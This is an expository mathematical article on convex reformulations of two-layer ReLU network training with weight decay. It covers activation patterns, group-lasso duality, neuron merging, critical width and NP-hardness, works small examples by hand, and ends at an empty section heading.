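# Convex reformulations of neural network training and what they reveal about learned features

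## Two-layer ReLU networks, weight decay and sparse selection

A convex reformulation of neural network training is a second optimization problem that has the same optimal value as the ordinary one but, unlike it, is guaranteed to have no false minima. Practitioners ordinarily adjust a network's weights in small steps that reduce the training loss until the results are good enough, and a 2024 post on ICLR Blogposts notes that it is then very hard to tell what the network has learned. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) replaced the training problem of a network with one hidden layer by a convex problem of finite size. Solving it amounts to picking a few items from a finite list that is determined by the training data alone. Later work extended the idea to some deeper networks. If the items correspond to what a network learns, someone could in principle list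 them all and check which ones the best network uses.

### The network and its training problem

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a single number. It has m hidden neurons. Neuron j has a vector w_j of d input weights and one output weight α_j. It forms the weighted sum x·w_j, replaces a negative result by zero (this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU) and multiplies by α_j. The network adds up the results:

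f(x) = max(0, x·w_1) α_1 + … + max(0, x·w_m) α_m

A constant term, or bias, needs no extra machinery: append a 1 to every input.

The training data consist of a matrix X with n rows, one per example, and a vector y of n targets. The rank r of X is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. Training looks for the weights that minimize

½ ‖f(X) − y‖² + (β/2) Σ (‖w_j‖² + α_j²)

where f(X) stacks the n predictions and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term is the squared loss. The second is weight decay, a charge on the sum of all squared weights, and the number β > 0 sets its strength.

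A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex problem asks for the minimum of such a function over a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its members. In such a problem, any point that no small step can improve is a best point overall, but there may be more than one. For example, the function (a + b − 1)² is convex, and every pair with a + b = 1 minimizes it. This matters a good deal when we ask which neurons a network contains rather than how well it fits.

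The training problem is not convex, and Pilanci and Ergen name two causes. One is the product of input and output weights. For a single neuron with input weight w, output weight α and one example, x = 1 with target 1, the settings w = 2, α = ½ and w = ½, α = 2 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, both weights equal 1.25, the output is about 1.56, and the loss is about 0.16. The other cause is the kink in the ReLU. Suppose α is fixed at 1 and there are two examples, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target 2. At w = −2 the neuron fits the second example and outputs zero on the first, for a loss of ½. At w = 1 it fits only the first, for a loss of 2. Between them, at w = 0, the loss is 2.5, so gradient descent from a small positive w converges to w = 1, where the loss is four times the minimum. A little weight decay lowers both barriers but does not remove them.

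### Activation patterns

The kink is less troublesome than it looks, because the training set contains only n points. For a given w, write down a 1 for each example on which x·w is at least zero and a 0 for each of the others. This list is the neuron's activation pattern; *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a record of the training examples to which a particular neuron attends. Put the list on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix D, and the neuron's outputs on the data become

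max(0, Xw) = D X w

which is linear in w for as long as the pattern stays the same. The weight vectors that share the pattern D_i form its activation cone K_i. It is a cone because stretching w by a positive factor changes no signs.

The number of possible patterns, P, is at most 2ⁿ for n examples, since each pattern is a string of n zeros and ones, and it is usually far smaller. Pilanci's lecture slides, *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), work through an example with the points (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0). With w = (a, b), the three weighted sums are 2(a + b), 3(a + b) and a.

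| Pattern | Condition on w = (a, b) | An example of w | Outputs on the three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | a ≥ 0 and a + b ≥ 0 | (1, 0) | 2, 3, 1 |
| (1,1,0) | a < 0 and a + b ≥ 0 | (−1, 2) | 2, 3, 0 |
| (0,0,1) | a ≥ 0 and a + b < 0 | (1, −2) | 0, 0, 1 |
| (0,0,0) | a < 0 and a + b < 0 | (−1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Three non-zero patterns remain out of eight binary strings. The four strings missing from the table all separate the first point from the second. No neuron can do that because (3,3) is 1.5 times (2,2), so the two weighted sums always have the same sign. Geometrically, a line through the origin cannot pass between two points on the same ray from the origin. Adding a bias would remove this restriction. Appending a 1 to each input gives (2,2,1), (3,3,1) and (1,0,1), which are linearly independent, so all eight strings occur. The list of patterns therefore depends on the inputs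 and how the engineer sets them up, but not on the targets y.

### Selection from a list

Statisticians have a standard tool for choosing a few items from a long list of candidates. Let each column of a matrix A hold one candidate, with one entry per training example. The lasso is linear regression with a charge on the absolute size of each coefficient, and it minimizes

½ ‖Az − y‖² + β Σ |z_k|

over the coefficients z. The charge sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which is easiest to see with a single candidate column a of length one. If a·y lies between −β and β, the best coefficient is zero; otherwise it is a·y moved towards zero by β. A squared charge (β/2)z² behaves differently. The best coefficient is then a·y/(1 + β), smaller than before but not zero unless a·y already was. So the lasso drops candidates that a squared penalty would only shrink.

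The method can work even when the list of candidates is very long. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004), Ng showed that when logistic regression uses this absolute-value penalty, known as an L1 penalty, the number of training examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant candidates.

The group lasso applies the same idea to groups of coefficients. It penalizes each group by β times its length ‖z_g‖, so each group is either included or excluded as a whole. Pilanci and Ergen's convex program is a constrained group lasso whose groups come from the activation patterns.

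Ordinary weight decay pushes whole neurons to zero in a two-layer ReLU network, even though squared penalties don't usually produce sparse solutions. Doubling w_j and halving α_j leaves the network's output unchanged, and among all such rescalings the penalty is smallest when ‖w_j‖ = |α_j|. *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* (Zeger and Pilanci, 2026), a tutorial for signal-processing engineers, shows that the neuron then contributes β‖w_j‖|α_j| to the penalty. If every w_j has length one, this is β|α_j|, the same penalty the lasso uses.

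The lasso also gives the simplest view of duality. The dual of a minimization problem is a maximization problem in which every admissible point supplies a lower bound on the minimum. For the lasso the dual variable ν has one number per training example. It is admissible if |a_k·ν| ≤ β for every candidate column a_k, and its value is ν·y − ½‖ν‖². The proof that this value is a lower bound takes two inequalities. Write R = y − Az for the residual, target minus prediction. Because ‖R − ν‖² cannot be negative,

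½‖R‖² ≥ ν·R − ½‖ν‖²

and because no candidate's product with ν exceeds β in size,

β Σ |z_k| ≥ ν·Az

Adding the two lines gives the bound, since ν·R + ν·Az = ν·y. Suppose a solver stops at an objective of 10.4 and an admissible ν gives a lower bound of 10.1. The solver is then within 0.3 of the optimum, whatever method it used. For the lasso, the best lower bound equals the minimum. The ν that attains it is the residual at the minimum, and every candidate with a non-zero coefficient satisfies |a_k·ν| = β, so the dual solution narrows down which candidates can be in the model. A non-convex problem also has a dual, and the bound still holds, but a gap may remain between the best lower bound and the minimum.

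### Convex training with infinitely many neurons

This argument does not require a finite list of candidates. In *Convex Neural Networks* (2006), Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues treated every possible hidden neuron as a candidate. The input weights are then fixed, and only the output weights are learned. The predictions are linear in the output weights, so a convex loss with an L1 penalty on those weights makes the problem convex. Bengio and colleagues call this lemma trivial, and it is, but the difficulty is now that the problem has infinitely many variables.

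The solution nevertheless stays small. Bengio and colleagues proved that an optimal network needs at most n + 1 neurons for the hinge loss, which is used in classification. Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*, extended the L1 penalty to sets of candidates too large to enumerate and proved that it still yields sparse solutions. Pilanci and Ergen credit them with the n + 1 bound for the squared loss. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, lowers the bound to n. These bounds follow from a classical theorem of Carathéodory. Each neuron's outputs on the training set form a vector of n numbers, and any weighted combination of these vectors can be rebuilt from about n of them without increasing the total weight.

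Bach compares this with kernel methods, an older family of models that correspond to a squared penalty on the infinitely many output weights. Their solutions also use n functions, but these are known before training, one for each training point. Under the L1 penalty, we know how many neurons suffice but not which ones. The L1 penalty does have a statistical advantage when the target depends on only s directions of a d-dimensional input. Bach's bound on the excess error then shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(s+3)), compared with n^(−1/(d+3)) without any assumption. Kernel methods do not adapt to this structure.

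Finding those neurons is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues' algorithm adds them one at a time. At each step it searches for the neuron whose outputs have the largest product with the current residual (or, for other losses, the corresponding gradient), adds that neuron and refits the output weights. When no neuron's product reaches the penalty level, the network is globally optimal. This is the lasso's dual condition applied to an infinite list. But the search is non-convex. For neurons that output only a sign, it means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which is NP-hard as the number of inputs grows, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. In 2006, Bengio and colleagues found on a toy data set that a common convex approximation to the search could be far from the exact answer. Retraining all the hidden weights after each insertion brought the network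 close to the global optimum, though they could verify this only with two inputs. Bach later concluded that the search is also NP-hard for ReLU neurons, even to approximate within a constant factor, and in 2026 Zeger and Pilanci still describe it as the approach's main computational bottleneck.

With two inputs, Bengio and colleagues could do the search exactly in about n³ steps. They rotated a direction through the full circle and noted each angle at which the order of the projected points changed, which happens at most n(n − 1)/2 times. The infinitely many classifiers reduce to finitely many cases because there are only n points to classify. The list of activation patterns is finite for the same reason. In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen built that list into the training problem itself, which removed the need to search for the next neuron.

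### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. Ng uses it for an input variable, Zeger and Pilanci for a column of the lasso's matrix, and Bach for a hidden neuron regarded as a function of the input. Pilanci and Ergen also contrast networks that learn useful features with very wide networks in the kernel regime, where almost no hidden neuron moves away from its random starting weights. In research on language models, the word can also mean a unit that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's internal activations.

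In the convex results, a feature is either the direction of a neuron's input weights or the column of outputs that the neuron produces on the training data. Neurons with different weight directions can produce the same column. On the three points above, the weight vectors (−1, 2) and (−2, 3) both produce the outputs 2, 3, 0, so they count as two features by their weights but one by their training outputs. On a new input (0, 1), the first gives 2 and the second gives 3.

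Pilanci asks in his slides whether neural networks are "automatically finding the 'best' features". Answering this requires a list of candidate features and a way to check a trained network against it. There are finitely many activation patterns, but a pattern does not determine a feature, because the direction of w can vary within the pattern's cone. The cone for (1,1,0), for example, is a 45-degree wedge containing infinitely many directions. Duality can certify that a network's objective value is optimal, but two networks with the same optimal value may contain different neurons. Whether the features of an optimal network can be listed and checked therefore depends on how much optimality constrains the direction within each cone, and on whether more than one selection of patterns can reach the optimum.

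## How the training problem becomes a finite convex program

The features of an optimal network depend on which activation patterns it uses and on the direction of the weights inside each cone. Pilanci and Ergen turn both choices into variables of a single convex program. They take the dual of the training problem, use the activation patterns to make that dual finite, and take the dual again to return to weight vectors. Below, (z)_+ means max(0, z) applied to each entry, so a neuron with input weights w produces the column (Xw)_+ on the training data.

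### Balancing the two weights of a neuron

The derivation starts by rescaling each neuron, multiplying w_j by a positive number γ and dividing α_j by γ. The square of ‖w_j‖ − |α_j| cannot be negative, so

½(‖w_j‖² + α_j²) ≥ ‖w_j‖ |α_j|

with equality exactly when the two lengths agree. The right-hand side does not depend on γ, and the choice γ² = |α_j| / ‖w_j‖ brings the left-hand side down to it. Take the neuron with w = 2 and α = ½. Its share of weight decay is (β/2)(4 + ¼) = 2.125β. With w = α = 1 it computes the same function and costs only β.

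Every neuron of an optimal network satisfies |α_j| = ‖w_j‖, because rescaling a neuron that doesn't would lower the objective. Zeger and Pilanci call this the "Neural Balance Theorem" and trace it to Yang and colleagues and to Parhi and Nowak. A balanced network is not necessarily optimal, since a network with all weights at zero is also balanced.

Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, measured how many dimensions balancing removes from the set of optimal weights when the inputs are single numbers. Such a network with m neurons has 2m weights. If the network is sufficiently wide, the set of optimal weights has dimension 2m − 2 without weight decay and m − 2 with it. Weight decay removes one dimension per neuron because a neuron can no longer be rescaled without increasing the training objective.

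Because only the product of the two lengths matters at the optimum, we can move all of it into the output weight. Let each w_j have length one and let α_j absorb the rest. The training problem becomes

minimize ½ ‖Σ_j (Xw_j)_+ α_j − y‖² + β Σ_j |α_j|

over unit vectors w_1, …, w_m and output weights α_1, …, α_m. Pilanci and Ergen also admit vectors w_j shorter than one. This changes nothing, because anyone could lengthen such a vector, shrink α_j to match and pay less. Conventions differ between papers. Zeger and Pilanci print weight decay as β times the sum of squares, without the factor ½, and with that convention the penalty here should be 2β.

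### A dual with one constraint for every possible neuron

With the input weights w_1, …, w_m fixed, optimizing the output weights is a lasso problem with candidate columns (Xw_1)_+, …, (Xw_m)_+. Its dual is a maximization over ν with one constraint per column. The full training problem minimizes the dual's optimal value over the w_j.

Pilanci and Ergen exchange the order, so that ν comes first and has to be admissible whatever neurons follow:

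maximize ν·y − ½ ‖ν‖²
subject to |ν·(Xw)_+| ≤ β for every w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1

This problem has n variables and infinitely many constraints. Each admissible ν gives a lower bound on the objective of a network of any width. The proof uses the same two inequalities as for the lasso, with (Xw)_+ in place of a listed column. These inequalities do not show whether the best lower bound equals the training optimum.

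The dual objective equals ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − ν‖², so the dual solution is the admissible ν closest to the target vector y. The admissible set is closed and convex, so this closest point is unique. If there is no duality gap, it equals the residual y − f(X) of every optimal network. All optimal networks then make the same predictions on the training examples, even if they contain different neurons.

Taking the dual again now would give back the infinitely wide network that Bengio et al. and Bach studied. To get a finite program, Pilanci and Ergen first rewrite the constraints.

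### Splitting the constraints by activation pattern

Inside an activation cone, (Xw)_+ equals D_i X w, so the ReLU drops out of the constraint. In symbols the cone is

K_i = { w : (2D_i − I) X w ≥ 0 }

where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal of 2D_i − I has a 1 for each example in the pattern and a −1 for each of the others, so the inequality requires x·w ≥ 0 on the former and x·w ≤ 0 on the latter. Neighbouring cones share a boundary, where x·w = 0 for some example. That example's output is zero under either pattern, so the overlap is harmless.

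Together the P cones cover the whole space of weight vectors. The dual constraint therefore holds for every w if and only if, for each i from 1 to P,

ν·D_i X w ≤ β ‖w‖ and −ν·D_i X w ≤ β ‖w‖ for every w in K_i

The factor ‖w‖ replaces the restriction to vectors of length at most one, since both sides grow in proportion when w does.

There are now 2P conditions, but each still refers to all the vectors in a cone. Within a cone, however, the largest value of a linear function over vectors of length at most one is itself the answer to a convex problem, and that problem has its own dual. Pilanci and Ergen use it to show that the condition with the plus sign holds exactly when some vector ρ_i of n non-negative numbers satisfies

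‖Xᵀ (D_i ν + (2D_i − I) ρ_i)‖ ≤ β

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. One half of this is easy to verify. If w lies in K_i, the product of ρ_i with (2D_i − I)Xw is a sum of non-negative terms, so adding it to ν·D_i X w cannot make the total smaller. That total is the product of w with the vector inside the norm signs, and it is at most β when ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The other half is the duality theorem for convex problems. The condition with the minus sign gives the same inequality with −ν in place of ν and a separate ρ. The infinite dual is now a finite one with 2P inequalities.

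### The second dual

Attach to each cone a vector v_i for the plus sign and a vector u_i for the minus sign, both taken from K_i, and consider the expression

ν·y − ½‖ν‖² + Σ_i (β‖v_i‖ − ν·D_i X v_i) + Σ_i (β‖u_i‖ + ν·D_i X u_i)

Suppose ν is fixed and the expression is minimized over the v_i and u_i. If ν is admissible, no bracket can be negative, so the minimum is reached when all the vectors are zero, and it equals ν·y − ½‖ν‖². If ν violates a constraint at some w in K_i, setting v_i or u_i to larger and larger multiples of w decreases the expression without limit. Maximizing this minimum over ν is therefore the same as solving the dual problem.

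The next move is to let the opponent go first. In general this could change the value. Pilanci and Ergen show that it does not do so here, because ν = 0 satisfies every constraint with room to spare whenever β > 0, which is a standard sufficient condition for convex duality without a gap. (They combine it with a minimax theorem of Sion.) With the v_i and u_i fixed, the best reply is

ν = y − Σ_i D_i X (v_i − u_i)

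Substituting it gives the convex program:

minimize ½ ‖Σ_i D_i X (v_i − u_i) − y‖² + β Σ_i (‖v_i‖ + ‖u_i‖)
subject to v_i in K_i and u_i in K_i for i = 1, …, P

The convex program contains no ReLU. Its predictions are linear in the variables, its penalty is a sum of vector lengths, and its cones are convex sets. It has 2dP variables and 2nP linear inequalities, so its size depends on the number of patterns P, which can be very large. The program is a group lasso on the blocks D_1X, …, D_PX with the added constraint that each coefficient vector stay in its own cone. This constraint ensures that a ReLU neuron can output D_i X v_i. Without it, v_i could give a negative value on an example that pattern i treats as active, and no ReLU neuron could reproduce the fit.

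### Recovering the neurons

A solution of the convex program translates directly into a network. Each non-zero v_i gives one neuron, and so does each non-zero u_i:

from v_i: w = v_i / √‖v_i‖, α = √‖v_i‖
from u_i: w = u_i / √‖u_i‖, α = −√‖u_i‖

Both neurons are balanced. The neuron from v_i outputs (Xv_i)_+ on the training data, which equals D_i X v_i because v_i lies in K_i. Its weight decay is (β/2)(‖v_i‖ + ‖v_i‖) = β‖v_i‖. So the network has the same loss and penalty as the solution it came from.

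The convex program has the same value as the dual, which is at most the training optimum. The training optimum is at most the objective of the network just built, which equals the value of the convex program. These values are therefore all equal, provided the network being trained has enough neurons to hold every non-zero v_i and u_i. The smallest such number of neurons is the critical width m*.

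Because the gap closes, both inequalities behind the lower bound must hold with equality, which restricts the neurons that can appear in an optimal network. Each neuron, scaled to unit input weights, must satisfy |ν·(Xw_j)_+| = β, and α_j must have the same sign as ν·(Xw_j)_+. A constraint can be tight while the corresponding neuron is zero, so Zeger and Pilanci's statement that the tight constraints identify exactly which groups an optimum selects is slightly too strong.

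Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, draw the change of variables for the smallest possible case, a single example x = 1 with target 1. They use the squared loss without the factor ½ and set β = 1. The original objective is

(1 − max(0, w) α)² + ½(w² + α²)

and the convex one, over v ≥ 0 and u ≥ 0, is

(1 − v + u)² + v + u

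Both problems have a minimum of 0.75. The network reaches it at w = α = 1/√2, and the convex program reaches it at v = ½, u = 0. When α is positive, a neuron in the network maps to v = w|α| in the convex program, so the two settings that earlier had a barrier between them, (2, ½) and (½, 2), both map to v = 1. The convex program thus replaces the product of weights, one of the two causes of non-convexity, with a single variable. It replaces the other cause, the kink, with a choice among cones, which it makes by leaving most of the vectors at zero.

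### A shorter proof by merging neurons

The same equality has a proof that needs no duality at all. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, begin with the same balancing argument but move the scale into the input weights, so that every output weight is 1 or −1 and neuron j costs β‖w_j‖. Suppose that two neurons w and w′ have the same pattern D_i and the same output weight. Replace them with a single neuron w + w′. A sum of two vectors from a convex cone stays in the cone, so the new neuron has the pattern D_i as well, and its outputs are

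D_i X (w + w′) = D_i X w + D_i X w′

This step leaves the predictions unchanged and, by the triangle inequality ‖w + w′‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + ‖w′‖, does not increase the penalty. Repeating it leaves at most one neuron for each pattern and each sign. These neurons, v_i and u_i, form an admissible point of the convex program with an objective no higher than that of the original network. The mapping from the previous subsection goes the other way, from the convex program to a network, so the two problems have the same minimum, provided the network is wide enough.

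The merging argument also limits the features an optimal network can have. The triangle inequality is strict for nonzero vectors that point in different directions, so merging two neurons that share a pattern and an output sign would lower the objective unless they point the same way or one of them is zero. Each optimal network therefore has at most two directions per cone, one for each output sign, however many neurons it contains.

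The data set with the points (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0) shows how the penalty fixes a weight vector's direction inside a cone. The weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (−2, 3) all produce the column 2, 3, 0, but their lengths are 1, about 2.24 and about 3.61. The vector (0, 1) is the shortest in the cone with these outputs, and it lies on the cone's boundary, where the third example gives a weighted sum of exactly zero. An optimal network cannot contain (−1, 2), (−2, 3) or any rescaling of them, because a multiple of (0, 1) would produce the same training outputs with a smaller penalty. On the new input (0, 1), the shortest vector gives 1, while the other two give 2 and 3.

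Wang and colleagues extend the correspondence to points that are not optimal, also without duality. They map any balanced network with at most one neuron per cone and sign to an admissible point of the convex program, and map admissible points back to networks, without raising the objective in either direction. (Their cones are slightly finer than those used here because they treat a weighted sum of exactly zero as a separate case.) *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) uses the merging step in adapting the convex program to a penalty on how sharply the network's output can change. The adapted program allows the same pattern to appear several times in the list, which has little effect under ordinary weight decay because duplicates can be merged.

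The proof by merging is easier to check, but it does not produce ν. We need the dual to get ν, which lets us test a given network against the optimum without first solving the convex program.

### Two data points solved by hand

Take two examples with one input each, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target 2, and no bias. A positive w activates only the first example and a negative w only the second. (The pattern in which both are active belongs to w = 0 alone, so it contributes nothing.) The two blocks and their cones are

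D_1 X = (1, 0), with v_1 ≥ 0 and u_1 ≥ 0
D_2 X = (0, −1), with v_2 ≤ 0 and u_2 ≤ 0

Write s = v_1 − u_1 for the prediction on the first example and t = u_2 − v_2 for the prediction on the second. It never pays to have v_1 and u_1 both non-zero, since reducing both by the same amount leaves s unchanged and lowers the penalty. The same goes for v_2 and u_2. The program therefore reduces to

minimize ½(s − 1)² + ½(t − 2)² + β|s| + β|t|

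and splits into two lasso problems with one coefficient each. The solution moves each target towards zero by β and stops at zero. For β below 1 the fit is (1 − β, 2 − β).

| β | Fit (s, t) | Residual ν | Non-zero neurons (w, α) | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) and (−1.22, 1.22) | 1.25 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| 1.5 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.375 |
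| 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | none | 2.5 |

At β = 0.5 the convex solution is v_1 = 0.5 and v_2 = −1.5. The mapping divides each by the square root of its length, which gives the neurons (√0.5, √0.5) and (−√1.5, √1.5). The loss of this network is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 and its weight decay is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 1, for a total of 1.25. The dual shows that no network has a lower total. With unit weights, the two possible neurons produce the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), so ν is admissible when both of its entries lie between −β and β. The residual (0.5, 0.5) is exactly at this limit, and its dual value is ν·y − ½‖ν‖² = 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25.

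At β = 1.5, one neuron is non-zero and the residual is (1, 1.5). The constraint for w = −1 is tight, since 1.5 = β, and the constraint for w = 1 has slack, since 1 < β. The network predicts zero for the first example because a neuron fitting that example would increase the weight decay penalty by more than it reduced the loss. At β = 1, both constraints are tight although only one neuron is non-zero, so the tight constraints do not identify which neuron is selected.

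Geometrically, the admissible set is a square centred on the origin with sides of length 2β, and ν is the point of the square nearest to (1, 2). Pilanci and Ergen describe very weak regularization using a different set, the convex hull of all the columns that a neuron with weights of length at most one can produce, together with their negatives. This hull is the smallest convex set that contains them all. As β tends to zero, the optimal value divided by β approaches the factor by which the hull has to expand to reach y. Here the hull is the diamond with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It has to expand threefold to reach (1, 2), which is consistent with the optimal value of 3β − β² for β below 1.

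Eshima and Yamada solve the general case of one-dimensional inputs without bias. The positive inputs and the negative inputs again separate into two lasso problems. With the scale of the network's output set to one, the combined slope on the positive side is

(|Σ x_k y_k| − β) / Σ x_k²

with both sums over the positive inputs. The slope takes the sign of Σ x_k y_k, and it is zero if |Σ x_k y_k| is at most β. The negative side works the same way. The cone constraints drop out of the calculation, as they did for s and t, but Eshima and Yamada point out that this simplification fails for inputs of higher dimension. Their formula also gives every optimal network, and there are many. At β = 0.5, the neuron (−1.22, 1.22) can be split into (−1, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose outputs on the second example are 1 and 0.5. The loss and the penalty stay the same. The number of neurons is thus not determined,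 while the two directions, w > 0 and w < 0, are.

In the example, the optimal network is zero everywhere when β is at least 2. Eshima and Yamada prove more generally that zero is the only optimum once weight decay is strong enough relative to the scale of the output. They also trained networks with 128 neurons on a data set of yacht measurements, with the squared penalty included in the loss. Under strong weight decay, stochastic gradient descent shrank all the weights to zero but Adam did not, so the convex program describes the best network without showing whether a given optimizer will reach it.

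### A sparse mixture of linear models

The convex program also changes how we can describe what a trained network does. On the training data, the predictions of an optimal network are

D_1 X (v_1 − u_1) + … + D_P X (v_P − u_P)

Each difference v_i − u_i is a linear model with d coefficients, and D_i restricts it to the examples in pattern i. The penalty sets most of these models to zero. Pilanci and Ergen conclude that two-layer ReLU networks are "sparse mixtures of linear models". *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* describes the list of patterns as a fixed dictionary whose coefficients the convex program finds. In this description, learning means selecting which subsets of the examples get their own linear models and fitting those models.

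The subsets in this "mixture" can overlap, and where they do, the linear models add up. In the data set with three points, Zeger and Pilanci list one model for all three points, one for (2,2) and (3,3), and one for (1,0) alone. Suppose a network uses the first two, with v = (1, 0) for the pattern (1,1,1) and v = (0, 1) for the pattern (1,1,0). On (2,2) and (3,3), both models are active, and their sum is the linear model with coefficients (1, 1), which predicts 4 and 6. On (1,0), only the first model is active, and it predicts 1. Two subsets and two pairs of coefficients therefore describe the network's behaviour on its training data completely.

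The solution is "sparse" in the sense that the group penalty leaves only a short list of linear models, but it does not set individual coefficients to zero within those models. If the input has a thousand entries, each remaining model will usually have a thousand non-zero coefficients and may still be hard to interpret.

The patterns also describe only the training examples. On a new input, each recovered neuron is active or not according to its own weights, so the linear model v_i applies on the whole half-space where x·v_i ≥ 0. A new input can therefore activate a combination of neurons that no training example did. In the network above, the input (−1, 2) activates only the neuron with weights (0, 1), so the prediction is 2. None of the three training points activates that neuron alone.

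## The conditions: width, weight decay and loss

Pilanci and Ergen's theorem holds for every data matrix X and every vector of targets y. It requires a wide enough network, a positive β and a convex loss. Weight decay must also be part of the training objective, and some optimizers apply it differently.

### Enough neurons

Width matters only in the last step of the proof, which turns a solution of the convex program into a network. A network with fewer neurons than the critical width m* cannot reach the optimal value of the convex program, so that value is then only a lower bound on the training optimum.

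The critical width m* depends on the inputs, the targets and β. In the two-point example solved by hand above, m* is 2 for β < 1, 1 for 1 ≤ β < 2, and 0 for β ≥ 2. Nobody can determine m* from the data in advance, but Pilanci and Ergen give an upper bound of n in one place and n + 1 in another.

Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, show that a width of n is enough. Neuron j of an optimal network adds a column q_j of n numbers to the predictions. If there are more than n neurons, these columns are linearly dependent, so some coefficients c_j, not all zero, satisfy Σ c_j q_j = 0. Multiplying each column q_j by 1 − t c_j then leaves the predictions unchanged for every t, and changes the penalty in proportion to t as long as no factor turns negative. That change must be zero, because otherwise a small positive or negative t would lower the objective.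 We can therefore move t until one of the factors reaches zero, which removes a neuron, and repeat until the remaining columns are independent and at most n neurons are left. A network with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples therefore meets the condition. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, remark that m* is much smaller than n in practice.

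Below the critical width, the best network can change abruptly with β. Mishkin and Pilanci prove this with a single neuron, no bias and two examples, x = −100 with target 1 and x = 1 with target 10. A negative w can fit only the first example and a positive w only the second. For β below 10, the lowest objectives in the two cases are

w < 0: 50 + β/100 − β²/20000
w > 0: ½ + 10β − β²/2

and they are equal at β = 100/11, or about 9.09. (The published proof drops a factor of ½ and puts the crossing near 9.91.) Just below this value the best network predicts 0 and 0.91 on the two examples, and just above it predicts 0.91 and 0. Its only feature has reversed direction. At the crossing the one-neuron optimum is 50.09, while the convex program has the value 49.67. A second neuron closes the gap, and the predictions are then 1 − β/100 and 10 − β, with no jump.

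Above the critical width, the predictions on the training data change continuously with the weight decay strength β. Mishkin and Pilanci state this for gated ReLU networks, in which a separate vector sets each unit's on-off pattern. For ordinary ReLU networks, it follows from the geometry of the dual problem. The dual solution ν is the admissible point closest to y, and the admissible set grows in proportion to β, so ν and the fit y − ν change continuously.

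### Does weight decay remove NP-hardness?

The theorem seems to conflict with proofs that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard. Kim and Pilanci cite Boob and colleagues for a proof covering networks with one hidden neuron, while Pilanci and Ergen cite the same work for two. Kim and Pilanci also cite a 2020 result by Goel and colleagues that it is NP-hard even to train one neuron to within a factor of (nd)^(1/poly(log log(nd))) of its lowest possible error. This factor grows without limit as the data set grows. Zeger and Pilanci cite a proof that training remains NP-hard when the number of inputs d is fixed.

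These hardness results all concern training without a penalty. Zeger and Pilanci write that Pilanci and Ergen's theorem "overcomes the NP-hardness of unregularized NN training for fixed d" by using weight decay. The theorem also differs from the hardness results in width, so we need to change the width and the penalty one at a time.

Without weight decay, a wide network with a bias can fit the data exactly in polynomial time for any d, provided no two inputs are the same. The construction uses n neurons. We choose a direction a for which the n numbers a·x are all different, and sort the examples so that these numbers increase, t_1 < t_2 < … < t_n. Neuron k outputs max(0, a·x − t_(k−1)), where t_0 is any number below t_1, so it is zero on the first k − 1 examples and positive on example k. We can then set the output weights in order, each correcting the prediction on the next example without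 changing the earlier ones. Zeger and Pilanci note that unregularized training takes polynomial time above a critical width, though their threshold differs from m*.

Suppose a fast algorithm could solve the training problem for a narrow network with weight decay for every β > 0. We could then run it with a β small enough that the penalty is negligible beside the differences in loss that matter, and such a β needs only polynomially many digits. This would give us the lowest loss without a penalty, which is the original NP-hard problem. Weight decay alone therefore does not remove the hardness, but at fixed d, enough width does.

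When d grows with the data, weight decay even makes a wide network harder to train. The all-zero network is optimal exactly when |y·(Xw)_+| ≤ β for every unit vector w, because adding a neuron that violates this bound, with a small output weight, would lower the objective. An algorithm for regularized training could therefore find the largest value of |y·(Xw)_+| by trying different values of β. Finding this maximum is the same problem as finding the best new neuron, which Bach concluded is NP-hard.

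| Training problem | d fixed | d grows with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons, with or without weight decay | NP-hard if m can grow with n | NP-hard |
| At least n neurons, β = 0 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| At least n neurons, β > 0 | Polynomial time, by the convex program | NP-hard |

The first row is qualified because a brute-force search over patterns, which Pilanci and Ergen estimate takes about 2^m n^(dm) steps, is polynomial in n when both d and m are fixed. They also claim that their own method's exponential dependence on d is unavoidable unless P = NP, citing Boob and colleagues' result for two neurons. That result covers narrow networks without a penalty and doesn't by itself extend to wide ones, so Bach's result supports the claim better.

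"Overcomes" therefore overstates the role of weight decay. A wide network without a penalty is easy to train because a great many weight settings fit the data exactly, and any of them will do. With weight decay, training has to minimize a combination of loss and weight size, which is harder. The convex program solves this problem in polynomial time for fixed d.

### A penalty that lets neurons merge

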